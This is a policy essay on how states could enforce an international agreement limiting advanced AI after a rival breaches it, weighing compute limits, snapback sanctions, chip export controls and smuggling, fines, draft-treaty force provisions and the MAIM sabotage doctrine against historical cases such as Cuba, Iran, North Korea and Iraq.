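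A breach of an ability limit is harder to ignore, because a system that can do most AI research by itself is a more obvious reason to act than a training run that slightly exceeds a limit on operations. But testers could argue for months about what "most" means, and State B could show them a deliberately weakened version. The developer might also cross the limit in a single training run, leaving State A no intermediate step at which to intervene.

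Using the two limits together would close some of these gaps. A breach of the compute limit could lead to an immediate inspection and a temporary halt, which State A could plausibly insist on even for a 10 per cent overrun. State A could hold back the heavier penalties until there was evidence of a dangerous ability. State B would find it harder to dismiss the threatened response to a small breach as a bluff, though it could still try to keep the whole project secret.

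A threat can remain useful after someone defies it, at least for a short time. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union was already secretly preparing to do so and went ahead. When the United States found the missiles in October, Soviet leaders feared an attack. Within two weeks they agreed to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a private assurance about missiles in Turkey. Kennedy had made the demand clear but left the consequences vague, so he could still choose how to respond.

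In 2013, an uncertain American threat was enough to get a large concession from Syria, but not complete disarmament. President Obama had warned against the use of chemical weapons, but after a sarin attack near Damascus he hesitated and asked Congress to approve air strikes. Syria still agreed within weeks to give up its declared chemical weapons, although investigators later concluded that it used sarin again in 2017.

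State A should make its first demand while State B is still unsure how State A will react. It could ask State B to suspend inference and offer to delay punishment in return. If State A did not respond for several weeks, State B would have less reason to fear punishment.

### Automatic penalties and Iran's snapback

State A could try to commit itself beforehand by arranging penalties that start unless someone acts to stop them. Congress has written sanctions laws that work this way, although presidents can usually waive the sanctions. The best-known international example is the "snapback" rule that accompanied the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

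UN Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted earlier UN sanctions on Iran but allowed any participant in the Iran nuclear deal to notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Russia and China therefore couldn't use their vetoes to stop the old sanctions from returning, as they normally could to block new ones.

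Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in July 2019, a year after the United States withdrew. The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but most members of the Council held that it had lost the right by leaving. Britain, France and Germany still had that right but preferred to keep negotiating. They sent their notice on August 28, 2025, after Iran had cut back inspections in response to Israeli and American strikes. The rule would have expired in October. The three governments offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

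No agreement followed. On September 19 only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deadline by six months also got four votes, and the sanctions returned that weekend.

Once somebody used the rule, it worked as its designers intended. But governments were still reluctant to punish, now at the stage of deciding whether to send the notice. The notice came six years after Iran's first breaches, and the approaching expiry date probably prompted it as much as the breaches did. Russia and China then declared the move invalid and refused to enforce the sanctions. In the extended game, the rule brought q close to 1 after the notice, while their refusal reduced L.

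An AI agreement could copy the reversed veto, which would be valuable because the United States and China are both permanent members of the Security Council and either could otherwise veto sanctions against itself. Thirty days is short enough to fit inside Gan's response windows, but six years of hesitation is far too long. To avoid that delay, the parties could let a finding by inspectors start the thirty days. A mistaken finding would then start them too, so governments would probably insist on a way to stop the process, and State B would try to use it.

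### Keys to one another's chips

Shared control over chips, which Finke mentions but does not rely on, would let State A punish State B by withholding licence renewals. AI chips would work only with a valid digital licence signed by both governments. If licences lasted 30 days and State A refused to sign new ones, State B's declared data centres would stop within a month. State A would not need to assemble a coalition or persuade its own companies to give up trade.

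Barnett writes that mechanisms for monitoring chips must withstand attacks by a state. State B would have the chips in its own buildings and plenty of time to try to defeat the mechanisms. Older chips have no mechanism for locking them, so State B could still run a few copies of its system on any it had kept.

State B would presumably respond by refusing to sign State A's licences. State A would then lose the use of its own data centres by punishing State B, which is the problem it wanted to avoid. Shared keys make punishment faster and harder to obstruct, but they keep the harm to State A low only if it depends less on AI than State B does.

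### Plan A and mutual destruction of computing power

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, accepts this mutual vulnerability and bases enforcement on it. In its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

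Under Plan A, data centres keep growing while regulators hold back improvements in training methods. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal collapses after years of construction, the race that follows will be much faster than one without the deal, because everyone will have far more chips. Forethought thinks this matters little to someone who already expects a race to end in disaster. But for someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent and expects a shortage of chips to keep progress slow, the deal could make things much worse.

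Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country places the computers it builds after the deal where the other can destroy them, or gives the other a switch that disables them. If one side attacked, the other would retaliate in kind, so either can eliminate most of the new computing power on both sides. This threat is more credible than most late penalties because State A, despite its own losses, would remove the hardware that makes State B's breach dangerous.

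But the penalty is so severe that State B could exploit State A's reluctance to impose it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay published in response, objects that the plan has no agreed procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough that alarms American regulators, and the two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The essay calls it doubtful that either government would put its economy at the other's mercy on those terms. The lack of a procedure also encourages gradual violations, because State A would be unlikely to destroy its own data centres over a training run 10 per cent above the limit.

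The same author raises two further problems in the discussion below the essay. First, a country could use the switch for reasons unrelated to a breach. For example, China might gain from destroying both sides' computers if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's. Second, nuclear deterrence relies on radar that can detect a missile launch, but the evidence of a dangerous AI project may be only the judgment of a panel of experts who disagree. A government has less reason to fear punishment for a breach if it doubts that the other side would recognise one.

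A member of the plan's team replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would accept a better design. The team thinks transparency and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle disputes case by case. That may well be true when a forbidden project is caught early, but after training, State A could destroy every large data centre in State B and still leave copies of the weights on small machines.

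More efficient methods of building AI would weaken the threat further, because threatening to destroy large data centres would not deter a government that no longer needed them. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant asked how a deal would stay stable if both governments knew of an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence and could use it secretly. He suggested that each would have to be frightened enough to hold back voluntarily.

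### Whether worried leaders would enforce

Barnett accepts that leaders might be unwilling to commit to using force against a violator. But he argues that if they were worried enough to restrain their own AI development, they would probably also be worried enough to enforce the agreement. This argument has some weight, because a government that has given up years of AI progress has shown that it believes such systems are dangerous, and a rival having a finished system is what it hoped to prevent.

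Greater worry about catastrophe can weaken some threats, though. In Gan's illustrative example, the leader is willing to restart when a race carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, but prefers to wait if that risk rises above about 53 per cent and the other numbers stay the same. Gan also uses the risks from the takeoff scenario that underlies his model, where racing from the start of the pause leads to catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. The threat to restart is then not believable at first, and no amount of monitoring can deter a breach. It becomes believable after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less dangerous, and at the original monitoring price the agreement holds only until month 10.4.

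A very frightened government therefore has more reason to disable State B's system and less reason to build its own. Barnett's argument works best for penalties that reduce the danger and poorly for the in-kind response, which adds a second dangerous project.

Whether the threat is believable also depends on what the leaders feared when they signed. Some may have feared losing control of AI, while others mainly feared that a rival would get ahead. After a breach, the second group might want to match State B's system, and could lose interest in removing State B's once they had their own.

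Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that an agreement on superintelligence would need such forceful enforcement. They argue that a race is so dangerous that states face a trust dilemma, in which each wants to hold back as long as it believes the other will. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state would therefore lose by breaking a working agreement, whereas in Gan's account it would gain. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 per cent chance that the other will do the same.

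If Katzke and Futerman are right, breaches should be rare and mostly come from mistrust. State A could then respond to a breach by proving its own compliance, which would be easier than punishment. But a government that has finished a prohibited system may have decided that the risk was acceptable, which would make its situation closer to Gan's game. Katzke and Futerman also argue that no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when survival is at stake. That casts doubt on written promises to punish, though perhaps less doubt on a switch that State A already holds.

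Leaders' beliefs could also change after the breach. If State B runs its system for two months and nothing terrible happens, some of State A's officials will conclude that they overestimated the danger. Barnett expects disagreement about how risky using such a model would be. State B would encourage doubts about the danger, perhaps by publishing reassuring test results or offering State A access. State A's own developers would have an interest in arguing that the agreement was over and that they should be free to catch up.

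The people who have to carry out the threat may also not be the ones who made it. Under Plan A's timetable, the United States would hold presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, between the agreement and the planned restart. Even a determined president could not act alone. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, and courts decide property disputes. An owner could sue to stop the government from letting a foreign rival destroy its computers. If the case outlasted the response window, State B could escape punishment even if State A's leaders were still willing to carry out the threat.

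## Economic sanctions and fines

Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or technology that a government imposes to influence or weaken another state. A president can usually impose them by signing an order, even if destroying a data centre would require the cooperation of Congress or the courts, so State A would probably turn to sanctions within days of learning about State B's system. After a breach, sanctions can raise the cost of keeping the system and deny State B what it needs to run or improve it. State A can also offer to lift them in exchange for rollback, in which State B gives up the capability it has acquired.

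*Averting Catastrophe* (Kittrie 2007), a legal study of why the nuclear non-proliferation regime was losing its power to deter, lists seven goals of sanctions. They include coercing a state, limiting what it can do, punishing it, deterring other countries and satisfying a domestic audience. A government that imposes sanctions mainly to punish or to please its voters has little reason to plan how they will end, and without such a plan a later bargain can fail.

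### What still works once the weights exist

It is hard to make State B give up a finished system through sanctions, because they do their damage slowly and the total has to exceed the system's full value. Suppose the system is worth 100 to State B, as in the earlier example, and sanctions cost it 5 a month. Sanctions would have to last more than 20 months to outweigh the system's value, and State B will decide based on how long it expects them to last. If it thinks State A will lift them within a year, it expects to lose at most 60 and keeps the system.

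Denial is more promising because it does not require State B to change its mind, but it leaves State B with the chips it already has. Suppose State B owns 100,000 H100s, with enough memory for about 6,000 copies of a trillion-weight model. Without an embargo, its stock would double every six months, the rate Gan assumes, and after a year it would have 400,000 chips and room for 25,000 copies. An embargo that stops 80 per cent of the new chips would limit it to 160,000 chips and 10,000 copies. That is far fewer, but still more copies than it could run when State A discovered the breach.

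Offering to lift sanctions in exchange for rollback could in principle remove the system altogether. The offer works only if State B believes that State A will lift the sanctions afterwards, and the United States has a poor record of doing so.

### Which inputs State A can cut off

Rented computing power is the quickest to stop, since the operator of a data centre outside State B can close a customer's account the same day. An embargo on new chips takes effect more slowly because State B can keep using the chips it has. Restrictions on chipmaking tools are slower still. The most advanced lithography machines, which etch circuit designs onto chips, come almost exclusively from the Dutch company ASML, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Without these machines, State B would struggle for years to replace imported chips with its own, but the restriction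 would not affect the system it has just trained.

Capital matters most before training, when a developer has to pay for a huge run. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Once the model is trained, State B's government can cover the smaller cost of running it if private investors leave. Closing foreign markets to the system reduces what the developer can earn from it, but not its value for weapons or research.

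These measures also suit some countries better than others. The United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips and the tools for making them. If China had to respond to an American violator, it would need a different source of pressure, such as restricting exports of rare-earth elements, as it did in 2025.

### American chip controls and Chinese developers

The best evidence on denying AI inputs comes from US controls on chip sales to China, which began in October 2022. These controls were not a response to China breaking an AI agreement, and China could not end them by giving up a particular model. When BIS (2026) announced its November rule on rented computing power, it cited national security and said it wanted to close a way around the existing restrictions. The controls are therefore evidence of how well denial works, but not of whether sanctions would persuade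 a government to delete a model.

The controls had large gaps from the beginning. In 2023, Washington had to extend them to chips that designers such as Nvidia had engineered to fall just below the original limits (Reuters, *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*). Companies in Singapore could still buy advanced chips without a licence until November 2026, and Chinese developers could rent them from there. In May 2026, BIS still had to explain in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that a 2023 rule also covered the foreign branches of Chinese companies.

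Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. It added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each probably sold. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

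Other evidence also suggests a large trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. American prosecutors have charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over a scheme to divert $2.5 billion of technology. In a smaller case, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment alleges that a company owner bought 27 servers with H100 chips, declared them to be for customers in Malaysia or Singapore, and had them shipped on to China. Researchers have also found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that point to training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips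 to China as pressure mounts*.

Estimates of how much of China's computing power arrived this way depend on whether they count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI leaves these out and puts the smuggled share at about a third. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, includes them and estimates that 22 per cent is smuggled and 24 per cent rented, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. The two estimates are roughly compatible, because Epoch AI's 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be 24 per cent of the 2.8 million, including rented chips, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have*.

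State A can reduce the rented share more easily. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rents computing power for training, preferably from overseas providers. If it loses all overseas access, it expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. Its next flagship might slip to the middle of 2027. Another developer, Z.AI (Zhipu), had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but may now need until the first quarter of 2027 or later. These figures are forecasts that anonymous insiders made within days of the rule, reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The same insiders partly blame the delays on American developers' safeguards against distillation. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects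 the safeguards to slow updates to existing models soon, and the loss of rented chips to affect the large training runs behind new ones.

Delaying State B's next system by six months could give State A time to negotiate or prepare a stronger measure, since Gan's response windows are between about six and twelve months. But the November rule gave data centres already serving Chinese companies 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain permission. State A would have to omit such a grace period or lose a good part of its response window.

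Chinese developers have responded by looking for substitutes. Moonshot has sought computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.AI claims that a new design lets its 750-billion-weight GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. Chan told Congress that China emphasizes efficient models partly because it is short of chips and capital. Sanctions that push State B's researchers towards methods that need less computing power would also make a compute limit harder to enforce.

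Chinese-made chips have been a weaker substitute so far. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's AI computing power in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* attributes this largely to the restrictions on chipmaking tools, which have held Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, to an older generation of production technology. Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in determining whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. The tool restrictions may be the most effective part of the controls, and they worked because the United States and its allies imposed them years before anyone needed them.

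### Licensed sales and the pressure to trade

The United States has also loosened its own restrictions. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, a version of the H100 with more memory, to approved Chinese customers. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains that, under a rule of January 15, 2026, BIS would review such sales case by case instead of presuming that it should refuse them. Exports to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing and a 25 per cent tariff.

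By May the government had approved the sale of about 880,000 chips, according to records cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). If Nvidia and AMD had delivered them all, the chips would probably have added more computing power in six months than was smuggled up to the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's central estimate. The companies did not deliver them all, partly because Beijing restricted imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland when Nvidia stopped its shipments in November, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

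American officials disagreed about whether these sales would help or hurt. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that some in the administration thought selling older chips would reduce demand for Chinese ones and so delay China's independence from foreign chips. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* argues that the sales would add to China's computing power and probably do little to slow its own industry. Beijing's import limits support the second view, since Chinese officials evidently meant to protect domestic chipmakers whether or not Nvidia could sell.

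Nvidia had lobbied for the change for months, and it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. State A's sanctions would face opposition from the same commercial interests. State A's chip companies would lose sales every month, while the danger from State B's system might remain hard to demonstrate.

### Automatic sanctions on India and Pakistan

The United States had tried to protect sanctions from this sort of pressure in its law on nuclear tests. A 1994 act required the president to impose sanctions on any country, other than the five recognised nuclear powers, that exploded a nuclear device. It gave him no power to waive them.

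India tested nuclear weapons on May 11 and 13, 1998, and Pakistan followed on May 28 and 30. President Clinton imposed sanctions on each country within days. The sanctions ended most American aid, arms sales and government credit, barred American banks from lending to the two governments, and required the United States to oppose loans from bodies such as the World Bank. The UN Security Council condemned the tests in June and asked both countries to stop their weapons programmes, but it imposed no sanctions.

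Congress began to relax the automatic penalties after about two months. Pakistan was a major buyer of American wheat, and in July Congress exempted the credits that paid for farm exports. In October it authorised the president to waive many of the other measures for a year. Clinton used that power in November, partly because Pakistan, much poorer and deeper in debt than India, had come close to default. Congress made the waiver power permanent in 1999. On September 22, 2001, President George W. Bush waived the remaining test-related sanctions on both countries because he wanted their help in Afghanistan after the September 11 attacks.

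Both countries declared they would stop testing, and neither has tested since. Neither gave up its weapons, and the United States later agreed to civilian nuclear trade with India. The law ensured that Clinton punished the tests, so it solved the problem of a president who hesitates to impose sanctions, but it could not commit later Congresses to bearing the cost. Kittrie calls the tests the first major step in the decline of the non-proliferation regime, and thinks the world's weak response added to the damage.

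An AI agreement with automatic sanctions would face the same difficulty, with chip exporters in place of wheat farmers. State B can also reasonably expect a waiver if State A is likely to need its help with a war or a financial crisis within a few years.

### UN sanctions on North Korea

Sanctions on North Korea lasted much longer and became much harsher. The country tested its first nuclear weapon on October 9, 2006. Five days later, the Security Council imposed sanctions through Resolution 1718 and told the country to abandon its nuclear and missile programmes. Kittrie thought these measures were weaker than those the Council had imposed for lesser threats. In 2016 and 2017, after further tests, the Council banned North Korea from exporting coal, iron and other goods that earned most of its foreign currency, and limited how much oil it could buy.

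North Korea kept building nuclear weapons under sanctions and had nearly three dozen by mid-2019. *Getting the Balance Right* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) describes how the country evaded sanctions through front companies, money laundering and cyberattacks, helped by lax enforcement in China, which accounted for more than 80 per cent of North Korea's trade. In 2019 the Trump administration chose not to seek new sanctions for medium-range missile tests that violated UN Security Council resolutions, because it hoped to preserve Kim Jong-un's promise not to test long-range missiles.

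Enforcement then weakened at the UN. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions after North Korea resumed long-range missile tests. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then receiving North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed renewing the panel of experts that had investigated sanctions evasion since 2009. The existing sanctions remained in force. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring group later that year, but it has no UN mandate and cannot oblige China or Russia to cooperate.

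State A would find it easier to restrict advanced AI chips than the Security Council found it to restrict North Korea's coal exports. North Korea needed only a neighbour willing to buy its coal, whereas so few companies can make advanced AI chips that a small group of governments could restrict them without the UN. The smuggling through Malaysia shows that this group would still need help from the countries where the chips go. It would need that help for years, and support might fade, as it did for the sanctions on North Korea when governments found other reasons to want good relations with it.

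### Iraq's sanctions and its disarmament

UN sanctions on Iraq stayed in place after it disarmed. The Security Council imposed an almost complete trade embargo in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Under Resolution 687, adopted in April 1991 at the end of the Gulf War, the ban on Iraqi exports would end once Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under inspection.

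Inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme and destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons. Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons itself in the summer of 1991 and kept few records, so it could not prove later that they were gone. It also hid its biological programme until 1995, which gave inspectors good reason to doubt its other statements.

American policy gave Iraq little reason to be more open about its weapons. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress made it American policy to support the removal of Saddam Hussein's government. The inspectors left that December, shortly before American and British air strikes. The UN lifted most of the sanctions only in May 2003, after the United States had invaded Iraq and overthrown Saddam. American investigators then found no stockpiles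 and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

The sanctions had some success in denying Iraq the means to build banned weapons, but they failed as a bargaining tool. Kittrie counts Iraq among the cases in which sanctions held back a nuclear programme, though ordinary Iraqis suffered badly from them. *Assessing the Net Effects of Sanctions* (Alexander, 2012) examined Iraq, Libya and South Africa and found that threats of regime change give leaders a reason to keep pursuing banned weapons, particularly when Congress adds unrelated conditions to the sanctions.

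State B could easily end up in Iraq's position. It can never prove that no copy of the weights survives, so sanctions that required such proof before being lifted would be permanent. State A would do better to tie relief to steps that inspectors can confirm, such as suspending inference at declared data centres and handing over chips.

### Making relief believable

Sanctions put less pressure on State B if it doubts that giving up the system will end them. Suppose the system is again worth 100 to State B, the sanctions cost it S in total if they stay, and r is the chance that State A lifts them promptly after State B gives up the system. If State B keeps the system, it ends up with 100 − S. If it gives the system up, it loses (1 − r)S on average, because the sanctions may continue anyway. Giving up the system is therefore better only when rS is greater than 100.

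Sanctions that cost State B slightly more than 100 are enough if it is certain they will be lifted once it gives up the system. If it thinks relief is 50 per cent likely, they must cost more than 200, and at 10 per cent, more than 1,000. If it is sure that the sanctions will stay, no sanction is large enough, because State B would suffer it whether or not it gave up the system.

Nicholas Miller, the political scientist who co-wrote *A Redline for Iran?*, argues in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that the United States has taught its adversaries to expect little reward for restraint. Besides Iraq, he cites three cases. North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years under a 1994 agreement, while the United States repeatedly delayed the promised benefits. North Korea also started a secret enrichment programme, which Miller dates to after those delays.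 Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003 in exchange for sanctions relief and informal security assurances, and eight years later NATO air strikes helped to overthrow its leader. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018 despite evidence that Iran was complying. Miller accepts that threats of sanctions have deterred some countries from starting nuclear programmes, and his own statistical work supports this, but he expects such threats to lose force if restraint goes unrewarded.

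He makes three proposals. Presidents should consult Congress more closely over such deals, perhaps by letting it vote on a joint resolution of disapproval, so that members are less likely to undermine a deal later with new sanctions. Relief should arrive quickly and be worth having, which may require government export credits and clear legal advice to companies about what business is now allowed. The United States should put non-proliferation ahead of its other disputes with the country, even if that means lifting some sanctions imposed for other reasons.

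The consultation proposal has a weak record. Congress held this kind of vote on the Iran deal in 2015 and failed to block it, and a new president withdrew from it three years later. Prompt relief looks more achievable. State A could sign the export licences and banking permissions in advance and have them take effect when inspectors confirm each step. Relief could also come in stages. Millar and colleagues cite proposals for North Korea that would begin by relaxing the enforcement of particular sanctions or suspending them temporarily. Starting this way limits what either side loses if the other backs out.

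The United States and China would find it difficult to put the AI breach ahead of their other disputes. American chip controls already serve several purposes, including keeping a lead in AI and limiting China's armed forces. If China broke an AI agreement and then reversed the breach, it would presumably want to know whether it would face the controls in place before the breach or looser ones. Washington has repeatedly tightened and loosened these controls since 2025, often for reasons unrelated to any particular Chinese model. The restriction it imposed in April 2025 on the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, lasted only until July. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that the next change would depend on China's conduct.

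Chips are also awkward to offer as relief because, if State B has hidden a copy of the weights, new chips would let it run the system on a larger scale. State A would therefore be wise to keep the chip restrictions until it is fairly confident about State B's intentions, and to bargain with access to banks, investment and ordinary markets instead. But State A can only offer that access if it has already restricted it, at some cost to its own companies, and State B would have found the threat of those restrictions less believable than the threat of a chip embargo.

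### Fines on developers

Governments can also penalise the company that trained the system. The EU's AI Act allows developers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce serious risks. They can be fined for failing to meet such duties, but the Act does not forbid models above a certain size.

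Whether a fine of this size would deter a developer depends on how much it could earn from the prohibited system. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €50 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, and the system raises that turnover by 10 per cent for one year, with the increase spread evenly across its markets and half of the extra revenue being profit.

| Outcome for the developer | Calculation | Gain after penalties |
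|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 50 × 10% × 50% | €2.5 billion |
| Maximum fine, certain to be imposed | 2.5 − (50 × 3%) | €1.0 billion |
| Maximum fine, 50 per cent likely | 2.5 − (1.5 × 50%) | €1.75 billion |
| Maximum fine and no EU sales of the system | (2.5 × 80%) − 1.5 | €0.5 billion |

The developer would still profit in every case. Even if a fine were certain, it would deter the developer only if the system added less than 6 per cent to its turnover. If the chance of a fine were 50 per cent, the maximum fine would have to be €5 billion, or 10 per cent of turnover, to cancel the gain. Investors might also value the company more highly for having the system. If the company were worth €1 trillion, a 0.15 per cent rise in its value would equal the whole fine.

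The result depends on the assumed 10 per cent. A system that only slightly exceeded the limit might earn much less, but the calculation counts only one year of profits. The fine is weakest against a developer that has investors but no products. A company with €5 billion in the bank and no sales would face a maximum fine of €15 million, or 0.3 per cent of its money.

A government that wanted the system built could reimburse the developer for the fine. If State B's government did not know about the project, it could impose heavier penalties than any foreign regulator could, including prison sentences for the executives who approved the training run.

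## Sabotage and military force

If State B can withstand sanctions, State A may consider disabling the system through covert sabotage, cyberattacks or air strikes. These methods can work faster than sanctions and do not require State B to change its mind. But they could start a war and may miss copies of the weights.

### Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI has published a draft treaty with rules on when members may use force. Under Article XII, any member state may take "Protective Actions" without prior approval if it has credible evidence that someone is developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. The target can be a private group or a state, including a state that has not joined the treaty.

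Force is supposed to be a last resort, so the acting state should first try measures such as trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies or when time is short. It may then sabotage AI development through cyber operations, intercept or seize chips, destroy hardware by military means, or disable particular facilities. Its actions must be necessary and proportionate, and it must limit harm to civilians where practical. It may not take territory or overthrow a government, and it must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

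The action must end once the treaty's inspectors certify that the forbidden activity has stopped, the target verifiably gives up the chips or other assets involved, or the acting state decides the threat has receded. Other members promise not to treat a measured action as aggression or respond to it with reprisals or sanctions. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, and members may respond if it finds the action was unnecessary or poorly targeted.

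The exception for urgent cases would probably apply to most breaches that matter. In the earlier example, sanctions needed more than 20 months to outweigh the value of the system, so a government with six months to respond could reasonably skip them. State A most needs the promise not to retaliate from State B, but State B has already broken one part of the treaty and can always claim that the attack was not "measured". The promise is more likely to restrain third countries that might otherwise penalise State A.

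### Whether the article covers a finished system

The article covers "deploying" superintelligence as well as developing it, so State A could invoke it against a finished superintelligence that State B was about to use. State B's system in the running example is a harder case. Training it used ten times the permitted compute, which breaks the limit but does not make the system a superintelligence, so State A would have to show that State B was trying to build one. State A would also struggle to argue that a stored file nobody is running is an activity.

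The conditions for ending an action are also a problem, because State B could argue that its forbidden activity ceased when the training run finished. It could also hand over its large chip clusters while copies of the weights remained on small machines. On one reading of the text, that handover would be enough to end State A's authority to use force.

The drafters could fix much of this by listing possession and use of a prohibited system among the triggers. They would then need a different end condition. As with sanctions relief, it should be something inspectors can confirm, such as suspended inference at declared sites and custody of the known copies.

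### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States might sabotage a rival's AI project even without a treaty that allows it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a government would see a rival's bid for dominance through AI as a threat to its own survival and would sabotage the project. The sabotage they describe ranges from covert interference in training runs to physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and expect the prospect of sabotage to discourage states from seeking dominance.

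The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack, but MAIM requires a state to act first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and adds that the threat can deter even if the victim never learns who sabotaged its project.

A state therefore has to recognise the right moment to act. The proposal's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months to years, and that better monitoring would let states draw an earlier line if necessary. MIRI's own position also assumes that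 governments can spot dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025) quotes a 2023 article in which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky urged governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Rivals may not see enough of each other's progress to act on it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the deterrence proposal underestimates how hard it is to follow a rival's progress by watching its chips and data centres. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Michael Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify a war. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly over many small steps, with no obvious threshold for an attack. He fears that two governments watching each other for a breakthrough would end up ready to attack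 at the slightest sign of one.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. A state can also begin with minor sabotage to show that it objects and is willing to go further. This answer is reasonable while a project is still under way, but after training, State B could use the weeks of minor sabotage to copy its weights and move them to safer places.

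MAIM may therefore be more useful against State B's next system. State A has missed its chance to interrupt the first training run, but it could threaten to attack any data centre that uses the finished model to automate AI research. Carrying out this threat would require good intelligence from inside State B's laboratories, since AI research is the hardest use of inference to recognise.

### The same attack before and after training

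Suppose State B has 10,000 H100s, enough to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in four weeks, and an attack destroys 9,000 of them. If the attack comes before training starts, the remaining 1,000 chips need 40 weeks for the same run. State A gains 36 weeks, or about eight months, which is longer than some of Gan's response windows. If the attack comes the day after training ends, State B still has the finished system and can immediately run about 60 copies of it on the remaining 1,000 chips.

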